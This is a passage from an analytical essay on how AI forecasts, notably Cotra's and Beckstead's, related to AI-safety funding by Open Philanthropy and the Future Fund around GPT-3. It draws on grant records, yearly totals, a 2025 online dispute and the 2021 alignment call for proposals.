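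New research groups were especially difficult to fund. In Open Philanthropy's experience, grants to inexperienced founders often led to complications that did not arise with academic research, so it held these founders to a higher standard. It had not worked out a policy on such grants, so each one took more staff time, which was already in short supply.

Tom Barnes, another reader, asked whether this meant Open Philanthropy had almost no full-time technical grantmakers before November 2022. He found that surprising for an organisation that had, by his figures, given more than $300 million for work on AI risk. A user called OllieBase pointed out that Daniel Dewey had been a programme officer for AI risk for several years. Dewey was there in 2017 and left before May 2021.

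If nobody took over from Dewey, Open Philanthropy had no full-time specialist in technical grants for at least eighteen months. That period included Chinchilla, PaLM and the surprising results on the MATH test. Other staff could still make technical grants alongside their main work. Karnofsky was in charge of the whole area, and Claire Zabel's team, which mainly helped people enter the field, funded some technical training. Neither Barnes nor OllieBase claimed inside knowledge, so the length of the gap is uncertain.

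The account fits what Cotra wrote in 2022. It also raises the question of why a rich foundation would let such a shortage persist. Linch, a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, doubted that staff time was the real limit. Linch wasn't sure that Open Philanthropy was trying very hard to hire, and noted that people who could have done the work well, such as Karnofsky, had moved to other projects. Perhaps the organisation preferred to save its money until it had a better strategy, or to spend heavily just before very powerful AI arrived.

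Linch was guessing about another funder's motives, but the objection is reasonable. The number of grantmakers is fixed over a month or two, but directors can partly control it over two years. If GPT-3 had convinced Open Philanthropy's leaders in mid-2020 that they had much less time than they thought, they could have treated technical hiring as an emergency. The staffing in 2022 suggests either that they were not convinced or that they tried to hire and could not find suitable people. Cotra's comments support the second possibility only for 2023, when she was about to begin a wider hiring round.

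Like Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund was short of staff in those years. Linch wrote that grantmaking capacity and the supply of good applications had historically limited the fund, although by September 2023 it mainly lacked money and strategic direction.

### The Future Fund's prizes for changing its mind

The Future Fund connected forecasts and spending much more explicitly. On 23 September 2022, seven weeks before its staff resigned, it offered prizes for analysis that would change its assumptions about AI. Beckstead and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed three probabilities and how far an entry would have to move them:

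| Claim | Current probability | Prize of $500,000 for moving it to | Prize of $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by the start of 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by the start of 2100 | 60% | 30% | – |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and either dies out or permanently loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

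The fund defined AGI roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less, or that changed the world as profoundly as such AI would. It also offered smaller prizes for the best new account of any of these questions, the best critique of its position, and useful entries that didn't change its views enough to win a large prize. The fund would judge the entries itself, but to reassure sceptics it arranged for a panel of superforecasters to read some of them too. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly withheld any large prizes, the fund would pay at least $200,000 to one of those entrants for each question.

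The fund said in its announcement that its interest in AI was "fundamentally dependent" on difficult judgements that outsiders had not examined enough. It thought that AI might be a sideshow, that AI might deserve even more attention, or that the fund might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. Learning that any of these was true would change how it gave away "hundreds of millions of dollars (or more)".

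The fund clearly stated that forecasts could change its spending, but was vague about how much. It did not say what it would do if its 20% rose to 45%, and a higher probability could have led it to choose different AI projects instead of spending more on AI.

A prize also required a large change. Moving from 20% to 45% multiplies the odds by 3.3. Cotra's odds for 2036 had risen by slightly less than that after two years of thinking. An argument that raised Beckstead's odds by the same factor as hers would have taken him from 20% to about 43%, just short of a prize. He cited her original report in support of his views and noted that her timelines had since become shorter, but he stayed at 20%.

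Beckstead's probabilities were his own and not necessarily those of his colleagues or the fund's donors. He described a yearly chance of AGI that falls gradually over the century, ending at about half its starting level. With a total of 60% by 2100, such a curve gives almost exactly 20% by 2043, so his figures are consistent. It also puts his median in the early 2080s, more than twenty years later than Karnofsky's for transformative AI and about forty years later than Cotra's.

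Funders did not need short timelines to give heavily to AI safety. Beckstead's timelines were among the longest, yet the fund listed AI among its top priorities. He evidently considered a one-in-five chance within twenty years reason enough, as Karnofsky had done with a chance of 10% or more.

Beckstead did not mention GPT-3 when he explained his estimate. He had long believed that computers would eventually be able to do what brains do. He had also long thought there was a real chance of AGI within twenty years, even before considering the details of the technology, and he cited a 2021 report by Tom Davidson that used this approach to estimate an 8% chance by 2036. He also took into account continuing progress in hardware and algorithms. Deep learning had impressed him enough that he could not rule out AGI within five to ten years, but no argument for such an early date had led him to change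 his estimate much. GPT-3 may have been part of what impressed him, but it wasn't central to his case.

In its announcement, the fund said it was also testing whether prizes could be a good way to give away money on a large scale. The amounts therefore reflect how much the fund had to give as well as how much it cared about the probabilities. The fund could also offer the largest prizes without expecting to pay them, because few entries were likely to triple anyone's odds.

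Nobody found out how a change of view would have affected the fund's spending. After FTX filed for bankruptcy, Beckstead added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid. Open Philanthropy reused two of the questions in a 2023 contest, in which six winners shared $225,000, less than a sixth of the Future Fund's top prize.

### Yudkowsky's accusation

In December 2025, as part of a public dispute over which forecasts had guided Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky wrote that two mistaken beliefs had controlled its spending before ChatGPT: that AGI was probably at least thirty years away, and that the chance of AI ruining humanity was below 10%. His main examples were Cotra's biological anchors model and a report by Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy researcher, which put the risk at about 5%.

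Yudkowsky recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that these reports represented the organisation's view, and that such views would determine whether MIRI, the research group he had co-founded, received funding. He invited people with inside knowledge to prove him wrong, but said it would not be enough to show that some staff had disagreed or that the organisation had acknowledged a 10% chance by 2036. He compared that acknowledgement to an expensively dressed passenger on a sinking ship telling people heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of sinking within a week.

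Yudkowsky wanted evidence that people with shorter timelines, or a higher estimate of the risk, had controlled substantial money, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind their views. When a reader asked about dates, he answered that only opinions from before ChatGPT counted. He argued that people lost respect before ChatGPT for saying that AI was close, and after it for saying that AI was far away. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had adopted whatever opinions drew the least contempt from the people it cared about.

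He also thought the effect spread to the people Open Philanthropy funded. In his view, researchers knew what their funder believed and either adjusted what they said or failed to get grants. If so, Open Philanthropy's long timelines would have influenced the whole field, including what its own grantees told it.

Yudkowsky was well placed to know what Open Philanthropy's staff had told him and how the organisation had treated MIRI, but he was not present when it decided on grants. He described himself as an outsider who had mostly stopped engaging with Open Philanthropy because he considered it a lost cause.

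### The replies

Rohin Shah, a former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, had seen some of Open Philanthropy's unpublished thinking. In reply to Yudkowsky, he conceded that if one had to ascribe beliefs to the whole organisation in about 2020, a median of thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be about right. Karnofsky's published median of 2060 also supports Yudkowsky's memory that leaders who disagreed with Cotra tended to expect AI later than she did.

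But Shah doubted that these beliefs had made much difference to technical grants. He argued that people nearly always want to prepare for AI arriving early, because they can do more about that now, and because other people will have plenty of time to work on the problem if AI arrives in forty years.

Buck Shlegeris made the same argument in more detail. He co-founded Redwood Research, a safety group funded by Open Philanthropy, and knew many of Open Philanthropy's staff. By his account, most of its AI safety money went to work aimed at scenarios with timelines under thirty years and a risk above 10%. He said many staff thought such scenarios likely, and many thought their work could achieve more in them. He wrote that the organisation's grants would have been very different if it had simply done what was best for a world with long timelines and low risk. The only document he cited as an example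 was Karnofsky's 2016 post.

A funder can think AI is unlikely to arrive early and still choose most projects with early arrival in mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a funder sees a 15% chance that AI arrives within fifteen years, and believes that a dollar spent now does ten times as much good in that case as it does if AI arrives later. Early arrival contributes 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 units of expected benefit per dollar and later arrival contributes 0.85, so early arrival accounts for 64% of the total.

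If the probability then rises to 35%, early arrival accounts for 84% of the benefit. The funder already favoured projects that suit short timelines, so its choice of projects need not change much. But the expected benefit per dollar rises 77%, from 2.35 to 4.15 units, which is a good reason to move money to AI from other causes. Shah and Shlegeris were discussing which AI projects to fund. Cotra's 2022 remark was about total spending on AI, which a change in timelines should affect more if there are enough staff to act on it.

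Karnofsky knew more than anyone else in the discussion about how Open Philanthropy made these decisions. He wrote that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent a lot of time asking what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years, and making sure it was doing the most important of those things. A 10% to 50% chance of transformative AI by 2036 had seemed to him plenty of reason to act urgently. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy a share and how to limit the risk, but doesn't need a full forecast of its price.

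Karnofsky also denied that shorter timelines would have led to better decisions. In his experience, the people who held them mostly wanted more money for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and less effort on policy. Some wanted Open Philanthropy to maximise the amount it gave away. He did not wish it had done more of that, even if AGI were only a year away.

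If this was also his attitude in 2020, a revised forecast could have changed Open Philanthropy's plans without increasing its spending much. But he was defending his own record, so he had an interest in showing that his forecasts had done no harm. He did not deny having made bad decisions, but he thought critics should discuss those decisions directly instead of inferring them from his timelines.

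Several people responded to Yudkowsky's wider claims about effective altruists in Oxford. Toby Ord gave the dates from his 2017 forecasting exercise, and William MacAskill defended Ord's record but admitted that his own timelines had been wrong. MacAskill also had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra had forecast in her report. Both men knew Oxford well, but neither claimed to know how Open Philanthropy chose its grants.

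Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had also worked in Oxford, told Yudkowsky that he was exaggerating a real difference of opinion. Cotton-Barratt had read Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as honest attempts to work things out in public. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest but thought they had badly underestimated how hard it is to keep beliefs from drifting towards what "funders and friends" like to hear. A pseudonymous reader, titotal, objected that nobody could yet call either set of forecasts bad, since neither AGI nor the disaster had happened.

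Yudkowsky had asked for examples from before ChatGPT, and there was one about the risk of ruin. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, including people who put the chance below 10%. This shows that Karnofsky, who was responsible for AI grants, did not share the low estimate Yudkowsky attributed to the organisation. Yudkowsky replied that such a cautious statement was no help on a sinking ship. He was objecting more to how Karnofsky expressed himself than to who controlled the money.

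Daniel Kokotajlo offered a different kind of counterexample. Yudkowsky blamed Cotra's report for long timelines, but Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, said that working with its model had changed his mind. He had replaced the assumptions in Cotra's spreadsheet with ones he thought more accurate and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by a method that could give either 2030 or 2050, and suspected that people chose the assumptions to match what they already believed. Kokotajlo accepted that this happens and that his own intuitions still played a central part.

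Yudkowsky thought groups of forecasters might have given Open Philanthropy the cautious answers it wanted. Another participant pointed out that superforecasters in 2022 had expected far less spending on training runs than Cotra had publicly assumed. Forecasters trying to please Open Philanthropy should have predicted much faster progress than they did. Yudkowsky accepted that this made an honest mistake somewhat more likely.

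Yudkowsky also cited Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, complaining that all the prize money went to people who argued for longer timelines or lower risk. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it had been looking for the best challenges to its own views, and that the winning entries had not changed the judges' minds much. The contest took place after ChatGPT, so by his own rule it is little evidence of how Open Philanthropy had formed its earlier opinions.

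The two sides disagreed about whether long or short timelines had guided Open Philanthropy's spending, but nobody in the discussion described GPT-3 as a turning point for it. Karnofsky and Shlegeris both said the concern that advanced AI might arrive early dated from 2016. Their accounts fit better with the organisation carrying out earlier plans than with it changing course because of GPT-3.

### Public reasons and private views

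Statements from the time have the advantage that funders made them without hindsight, but funders also had reasons to be careful about what they published. The participant who recalled the confidential talk of 2018 thought such secrecy about short timelines was an important part of how the organisation formed and expressed its beliefs. If so, its published timelines may have been longer than the ones its advisers used privately, and a later change in what it published may have reflected a change in candour rather than in belief.

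Open Philanthropy's staff could also keep quiet because they did not want grantees to adapt their opinions to the funder's. Someone there gave this reason for refusing to tell Shah, who was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, what they believed on some question. Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues were too opinionated to adapt their views in this way. The incident counts against Yudkowsky's picture of a funder rewarding agreement, though it illustrates why researchers outside the organisation might know little about its real views.

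Concern about appearances may have affected the size of grants. According to a report one participant cited, Open Philanthropy considered amounts between $500,000 and $1.5 million for an early grant to MIRI and chose the lowest because of the signal a larger sum would send. Anyone inferring the organisation's timelines from that grant would have been misled.

Memories have the opposite weakness, because by 2025 AI had advanced much faster than most people had expected, and anyone who had worked on it had a reason to remember being less surprised than they were. Hindsight could have produced Shlegeris's statement that many staff had medians below thirty years, and he offered no records to support it. Karnofsky and Shah are more convincing when they acknowledge long timelines, because those had become embarrassing by 2025. Yudkowsky's memory of what staff told him is plausible because it matches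 the reports they had published.

One reader wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they had to keep private. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but if the author releases the text later, anyone can check that it produces the same code. If Open Philanthropy's advisers had done this in 2018, they could have proved in 2025 what they had believed. Ord's 2017 curves nearly served this purpose, since he could read the dates off the originals.

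The history of Davidson's successor to the biological anchors model can also be partly checked. He published it two months after ChatGPT came out, but someone who had worked on the engineering said that the basic model and argument had existed in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features and responding to comments, and the report was essentially finished well before ChatGPT's release. This account counts against the cynical explanation that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines became respectable. Shah added that a large, dysfunctional organisation could hardly have noticed the change in opinion, revised its strategy and polished a long report within two months.

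By the end of 2021, at least one Open Philanthropy researcher, Davidson, had a model that pointed to earlier dates than Cotra's. This suggests that grantmakers had estimates other than hers available, but it doesn't establish that they used Davidson's.

Jacob Steinhardt said that Open Philanthropy had funded the forecasting contest he set up in 2021, correcting Yudkowsky's critics, who had assumed it had not. One participant had searched Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants for Steinhardt's name and for Berkeley, where he worked, and found nothing that seemed to match. Steinhardt guessed that Open Philanthropy had paid the forecasting company, Hypermind, directly.

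## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy's public grants database lists the recipient, amount and month of each award. Staff entered most of the details before anyone was arguing about how well the organisation had forecast AI, so hindsight affects them less than it affects people's memories. The largest AI award from 2015 to 2022 went to a think tank in January 2019, sixteen months before GPT-3 and a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2.

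### Yearly totals

The think tank is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which advises the US government on policy. Another large grantee is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley's safety research group. The table's amounts for 2015 to 2021 are minimums because they count only fifteen awards, including the largest. The 2022 figure is the sum of 47 awards under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and the 2023 figure comes from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

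| Year | $ million | Awards included |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | At least 1.2 | Future of Life Institute |
| 2016 | At least 5.6 | CHAI, for five years |
| 2017 | At least 33.8 | OpenAI (30.0) and MIRI (3.8), each for three years |
| 2018 | At least 1.1 | Doctoral fellowships |
| 2019 | At least 57.3 | CSET (55.0, for five years), fellowships (2.3) |
| 2020 | At least 10.0 | MIRI (7.7, for two years), fellowships (2.3) |
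| 2021 | At least 69.7 | CSET (46.9), CHAI (12.0), Redwood Research (9.4), two others (1.4) |
| 2022 | About 72 | All 47 |
| 2023 | About 46 | All |

The minimums leave out fairly little. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, from July 2022, Vasco Grilo analysed 107 awards and projected the trend to 2025 and 2030. Those projections imply an average of about $31 million a year for 2015 to 2021, or $216 million in total, in 2020 dollars. The fifteen awards total $179 million, so the rest amount to less than $40 million. Even if all the missing grants dated from 2020, that year's total would still be lower than those of 2019 and 2021.

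Adding the figures for 2022 and 2023 to Grilo's $216 million gives about $334 million. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Open Philanthropy's total for AI safety at $336 million, about 12% of all its grants. Open Philanthropy's own running total was higher, at more than $370 million on an undated version of its website and more than $450 million in a later version, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Both probably include grants from after 2023.

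Some other published totals are hard to reconcile with the awards. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019, but CSET was awarded $55 million that January, so the estimate can't have included the full award. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the whole field's spending in 2017 at about $9 million, which is less than one year's share of the award to OpenAI.

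The median Metaculus forecast for 2021 was $50.3 million, and the question resolved at $64.1 million. The six awards in the table total over $5 million more than the resolved figure. Open Philanthropy often posts grants months after making them, so the most likely explanation is that it had not yet posted some 2021 awards when the question resolved. Without Redwood's November 2021 award, for example, the other five total $60.3 million, which leaves a plausible $3.8 million for smaller grants.

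### Labels and late changes

The way the database labels grants by cause is a bigger source of error. The website can show several labels for one grant, but the downloadable file kept only one. When Grilo wrote his first analysis, only three grants in the file had the AI label, so he used the website's labels instead.

A month later, Grilo (2022) used the file's labels to compare causes in *Linear regressions of the annual amount granted by Open Philanthropy*. AI grants appeared to grow by $3.1 million a year, a third of his earlier figure of $9.3 million. The straight line explained 37.5% of the variation between years, exactly as it would if six of the seven years were zero and all the money fell in the last. The slope therefore probably reflects a few grants from 2021 that happened to be labeled as AI.

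The same problem led a reader of *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 compilation, to wrongly conclude that Open Philanthropy had granted only $1.8 million for AI in the first eight months of that year, a tenth of what the Future Fund had given. The compiler replied that AI was a subcategory of "Longtermism", and that the file listed one AI grant of more than $13 million under only the broader label. Awards with the AI label from those eight months total about $59 million.

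Open Philanthropy has also moved grants between categories. A $58,141 award to the University of Illinois for developing a course was once listed under community growth, but Good Ventures' *Grants Database* now lists it under AI. (Moskovitz and Tuna pay for most of Open Philanthropy's grants through their foundation, Good Ventures.) That award is small, but categorization can greatly change estimates of AI spending. In 2022 Open Philanthropy awarded more than $70 million for effective altruist community growth with a long-term focus, about as much as it awarded for AI. This included $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Not all of the community growth money was AI spending, but some of it brought people into the field, and an estimate that excludes the whole category misses that.

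The amount listed for an award can change. An April 2022 entry for alignment projects rose from $14.5 million in an early copy of the database to $16.6 million. Open Philanthropy revised the 2021 award to CHAI as late as April 2024. The funder also leaves some grants out of the database permanently. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an update by another compiler, uses a separate source for 2024 and 2025 to allow for grants that were unpublished or not yet published, and warns that the figures for those years aren't comparable with earlier ones.

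### How one award makes a jump

The database counts the full value of a multi-year grant in the month it was awarded. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* warns that other organisations count such grants differently. The choice of method can determine whether the records show a jump in funding after GPT-3.

CSET is the extreme case. Open Philanthropy gave it $55 million over five years in January 2019, then $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million over three years that August. CSET said the third round was $42 million and would last through 2025. The difference is a separate $3.3 million biosecurity award, which Good Ventures lists in the same month. Without it, CSET received $101.9 million for seven years, or about $14.6 million a year.

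The table below compares 2020 with 2021 using the larger awards. It divides each grant with a stated term equally between calendar years, starting with the year of the award. Grants without a stated term count in full in the year of the award, and for simplicity so do the fellowships.

| Method | 2020, $ million | 2021, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By award date | 10.0 | 69.7 | +59.7 |
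| Spread over stated terms | 18.3 | 49.1 | +30.8 |
| The same, with CSET's money even over 2019–2025 | 21.8 | 31.7 | +9.8 |
| By award date, without CSET | 10.0 | 22.8 | +12.8 |
| Spread, without CSET | 7.3 | 17.1 | +9.8 |

Funding rose sevenfold in the year after GPT-3 when grants are counted by award date. If CSET's money is instead counted as it was spent, assuming an even rate over time, the rise is only 45%, and nearly all of that is the $9.4 million for Redwood, a new grantee.

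The award date is the better guide to when a funder decided, because that is when it commits the money. But counting the whole award on that date exaggerates the change in support. The 2016 award to CHAI was $5.6 million for five years and the 2021 award was $12 million for five years, so support rose from $1.1 million to $2.4 million a year. A chart of awards would show nothing in 2020 and $12 million in 2021.

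### Seven points and a trend line

Grilo's first analysis fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021, after adjusting for inflation. In millions of 2020 dollars, it is roughly:

total = 31 + 9.34 × (year − 2018)

The line rises from about $3 million in 2015 to $59 million in 2021 and explains 42% of the variation between years (R² = 0.42). The p-value is 0.114, so if there were no underlying trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. A p-value isn't the probability that a trend is real, though Grilo describes this one as 90% confidence that the annual amount had grown. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from a fall of about $3 million a year to a rise of about $22 million.

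Annual totals vary widely because a few grants are very large. Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant is about $257,000, and the mean is $1.67 million. When a commenter questioned the statistics, Grilo tested the grant sizes and found that they fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. There are about 15 grants in an average year, so the total depends mostly on whether it includes a very large one. Grilo found no meaningful trend in the size of individual grants (R² = 0.004).

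A funder that responded to GPT-3 might have begun increasing its grants faster or raised them at once to a higher level. Seven yearly totals can't show either change, because five of the years ended before GPT-3 came out, 2020 is split between before and after, and a new growth rate can't be measured from 2021 alone.

A sudden jump would be easier to detect, but it would still have to be very large. Grilo's results imply that yearly totals typically differ from the trend line by about $26 million. If the totals for 2015 to 2020 varied as much around their own trend, the 2021 total would have to be nearly $100 million above that trend to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Open Philanthropy did not award that much for AI in any year up to 2023, so GPT-3 could have led it to double its AI budget without this test detecting the increase.

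Grilo extended the line to 2025 and got $105 million, with inflation. Charles (2021) put the question to Metaculus in *How much money will Open Philanthropy grant towards AI risk reduction*, and the forecasters' latest estimate before it closed was lower, at $75.5 million. A straight line does not account for the large grants that ran through those years and would not need replacing until they ended.

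### The other funders

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* combines Open Philanthropy's grants with those of the other main funds:

| Funder | AI safety grants, $ million | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 336 | Apparently 2015–2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 53 | From 2019 |
| Future Fund | 32 | February–August 2022 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 10 | From 2017 |

Total funding across the chart grows by an average of about $13 million a year. The compiler removed Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid counting them twice. The compiler also left out Future Fund grants made after 1 August 2022, because recipients had to return many of them. Some of the earlier grants may never have reached their recipients, so the $32 million figure could be too high.

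The Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $53 million from 2019 to 2023, including about $30 million in 2023. It had averaged less than $6 million a year over the previous four years. Its largest increase came after ChatGPT's release, more than two years after GPT-3's. Part of that increase came from Lightspeed Grants, a new programme with the same main donor, which is included in the 2023 figure.

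The chart also includes some large cryptocurrency gifts but leaves out the largest, a $665 million donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021. Including it would make AI safety funding appear to rise sharply that year, although the institute could not spend anywhere near that much right away.

The chart leaves out smaller funds, most individual donors, universities and AI companies. A rough calculation in the survey puts the companies' contribution at $32 million a year ($19 million to $54 million). It multiplies the estimated number of safety staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Conjecture by about twice their typical salary. Anthropic and Conjecture did not exist in 2020, so some of the growth in safety work since then is missing from grant records.

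The survey's estimates for universities run from $220,000 to $64 million, depending on whether they include only academics in the effective altruism movement or also others working on related topics. Toby Ord's estimate for all spending on AI risk in 2020 was also wide, at $10 million to $50 million. An increase of $10 million or $20 million after GPT-3 could easily go undetected in ranges this wide.

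### Which grants could have responded to GPT-3

Individual awards are more informative than totals, because it is possible to ask what each was for and whether the recipient already had support. These are Open Philanthropy's ten largest AI awards from 2020 to 2022:

| Date | Recipient or purpose | $ million | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | MIRI | 7.7 | Renewal |
| January 2021 | CHAI | 12.0 | Renewal |
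| January 2021 | CSET | 8.0 | Further support |
| August 2021 | CSET | 38.9 | Further support |
| November 2021 | Redwood Research | 9.4 | New |
| March 2022 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology, research on AI trends | 13.3 | Unclear |
| April 2022 | Alignment projects using deep learning | 16.6 | New |
| July 2022 | Center for a New American Security | 4.8 | Further support |
| August 2022 | Redwood Research | 10.7 | Renewal |
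| November 2022 | Center for AI Safety | 5.2 | New |

MIRI's award is the only one from before GPT-3, and its timing can be explained without scaling laws. MIRI was a long-standing grantee known for theoretical work, and its previous grant, made in October 2017, was for three years. The new award did come a month after the scaling-laws paper, which at least one Open Philanthropy researcher had read in draft.

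None of the ten large awards dates from the seven months after GPT-3's release. If the model shocked Open Philanthropy, the funder did not respond with a large award in 2020.

Of the $127 million, $71 million (56%) went to recipients it had supported before GPT-3, and $42 million went to new grantees and projects, including Redwood's renewal. The rest went to MIT. The "(2022)" in the title of MIT's award suggests an earlier grant but doesn't show whether that grant came before or after May 2020.

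CHAI's five-year grant began in August 2016, so it was due for renewal in the summer of 2021 regardless of GPT-3. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* says that a longer commitment and more money would let the centre expand its research and student training. GPT-3 may have influenced the decision to double the annual amount, but a successful young research centre would often get an increase after five years.

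CSET's 2021 awards also built on an earlier grant, which Open Philanthropy explains in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more demands to act if AI kept progressing quickly, and thought their national security advisers tended to care too much about staying ahead technologically and too little about accidents and arms races. It also had confidence in the centre's founder, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency.

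It acknowledged that the grant might be premature and that drawing attention to AI might lead to harmful early regulation. It called the grant large by its own standards, partly because a new centre needs a long commitment. It was still giving less each year for AI than for global health or scientific research.

Open Philanthropy gave a much shorter explanation for the August 2021 award, saying that it wanted to add to its original support, particularly for work on security and AI. Luke Muehlhauser investigated both grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* connects its support for CSET with preparing governments for transformative AI, so timelines were probably relevant, but that had been true of its AI programme since 2016. The two later awards came while the first was still being paid out, which could be a sign of urgency or of a centre that had grown faster than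 planned.

A few smaller awards have purposes that are hard to imagine without GPT-3 or a similar model. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment* records $425,800 in October 2021 for Ethan Perez to hire four engineers to study language models that pursue the wrong goals. A similar award of $464,000 followed in August 2022. In 2022, four awards mentioned language models in their titles, totaling $1.2 million, less than 2% of the AI total.

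Grant titles are a crude guide, because general support can pay for work on language models. The new alignment projects are more likely to have been a direct response to GPT-3, since the programme was specifically for deep learning. Nick Beckstead co-wrote the section of its call for proposals that explained the risks, and a year later his median date for AGI was still in the 2080s. This suggests that the funder was more likely responding to what AI systems could do than to a much shorter timeline, though Beckstead was not the only person involved.

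Funding for doctoral fellowships follows no clear pattern. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists $2.3 million for the classes of 2019 and 2020, $1 million for 2021 and $1.8 million for 2022. A funder might cut long training programmes if it came to expect AI much sooner, but the small 2021 class is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy's expectations had changed.

### Before and after Cotra's revision

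Ajeya Cotra published her revised median of about 2040 in an August 2022 post. Eight of the ten awards, with 87% of the money, came before that month. Redwood's $10.7 million renewal was also dated August 2022, but a funder would normally start work on a grant that size well before awarding it. Only the Center for AI Safety's award could plausibly have resulted from her post.

The full list for 2022 shows a similar pattern. Open Philanthropy awarded about $48 million for AI from January to July ($6.8 million a month) and about $25 million from August to December ($4.9 million a month). Awards became more frequent, with 24 in the first seven months and 23 in the last five. But 16 of those 23 came in November and December, when FTX had collapsed and Open Philanthropy was helping people who had lost money, so the increase is weak evidence of shorter timelines.

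But Cotra had been changing her mind for two years, so a grantmaker could have heard about it from her in 2021 and acted on it a year before the public knew. Award dates can't rule this out, but records of internal discussions might, particularly if they covered the people who investigated the grants. For CSET, for example, Muehlhauser's private timelines in the summer of 2021 would be more useful than Cotra's.

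Application deadlines can help show what prompted a grant. The alignment awards date from April 2022, the month Google published PaLM, but Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals by 1 December 2021. It therefore decided to run the programme before Chinchilla, PaLM or the surprising results on the MATH test. GPT-3 or a private change in timelines in 2020 or 2021 could have prompted the programme, but the events that changed many forecasters' minds in 2022 came too late to do so.

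Open Philanthropy was already spending heavily on AI before GPT-3. It awarded $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to CSET in 2019, so GPT-3 can't have persuaded it to start. The records can't show whether its awards in 2021 and 2022 would have been smaller without GPT-3, because nobody recorded what it would otherwise have given.

In 2023, when ChatGPT was in wide use and Cotra's shorter timelines were public, Open Philanthropy's AI awards fell from about $72 million to $46 million. Some grantees still had money from multi-year awards, and the organisation had too few staff to find and judge new grants.

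## New research groups and what they gave funders to support

Open Philanthropy gave Redwood Research $9.4 million in November 2021, a grant it could not have made before Redwood opened a few months earlier. Funders spend more when they have more good projects to support, even if their timelines and standards stay the same. GPT-3 may have increased spending this way, by giving safety researchers a new kind of system to study.

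### What GPT-3 made it possible to study

Cotra described the opportunity in March 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, using medical advice as her main example. GPT-3's training data included so much text about symptoms and remedies that the model could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit could, but when asked, it tended to imitate a random internet user. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways to get the best advice out of such a model, and to check that it was the best, when the model's medical knowledge exceeded their own. She saw this as a small version of the problem of supervising AI whose knowledge exceeds people's in every field.

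She suggested an experiment called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more skilled than one group of people but less skilled than another. Expert programmers might first train a model to write short functions. People who can't program would then try to train their own version to the same standard, perhaps by dividing the work or having other models explain the code to them. Comparing the two versions would show how close they had come.

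Cotra wrote that this kind of work "only became possible to do extremely recently", and mostly inside AI companies. She recommended using models with far more than a billion parameters, so GPT-2, with 1.5 billion, would barely have qualified. The closest example she knew of was a 2020 study that used human ratings to train a language model to summarise Reddit posts. The model's summaries were better than the ones the posters had written themselves.

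Her main argument was that engineers usually learn by building prototypes, which is true regardless of when transformative AI arrives, though she thought practical experience would be especially valuable if there was little time left. She added that Open Philanthropy was very unsure whether to prioritise this work and was not taking applications for it, but it was taking them seven months later.

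### The 2021 call for proposals

Asya Bergal posted the call on LessWrong on 28 October 2021, as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP*. She and Nick Beckstead wrote most of it, and Cotra helped with the part on human feedback. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1 million per project for up to two years, in four research directions:

| Direction | What applicants would do | Recipients named in 2022 |
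|---|---|---|
| Measuring and forecasting risks | Measure specific failures, and how they change as systems improve | 2 |
| Enhancing human feedback | Help people judge work that is too hard or slow for them to check unaided | 7 |
| Interpretability | Work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour | 6 |
| Truthful and honest AI | Build systems that avoid falsehoods and report what they believe | 7 |
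| Other | – | 2 |

Open Philanthropy's draft *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* states the premise most fully. In it, Beckstead and Bergal thought it plausible that AI would do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people "later this century". They cited Cotra's 2020 report, two reports by Tom Davidson and Karnofsky's essays. The case therefore relied partly on forecasts, but people with median forecasts of 2040 and 2080 could both accept it.

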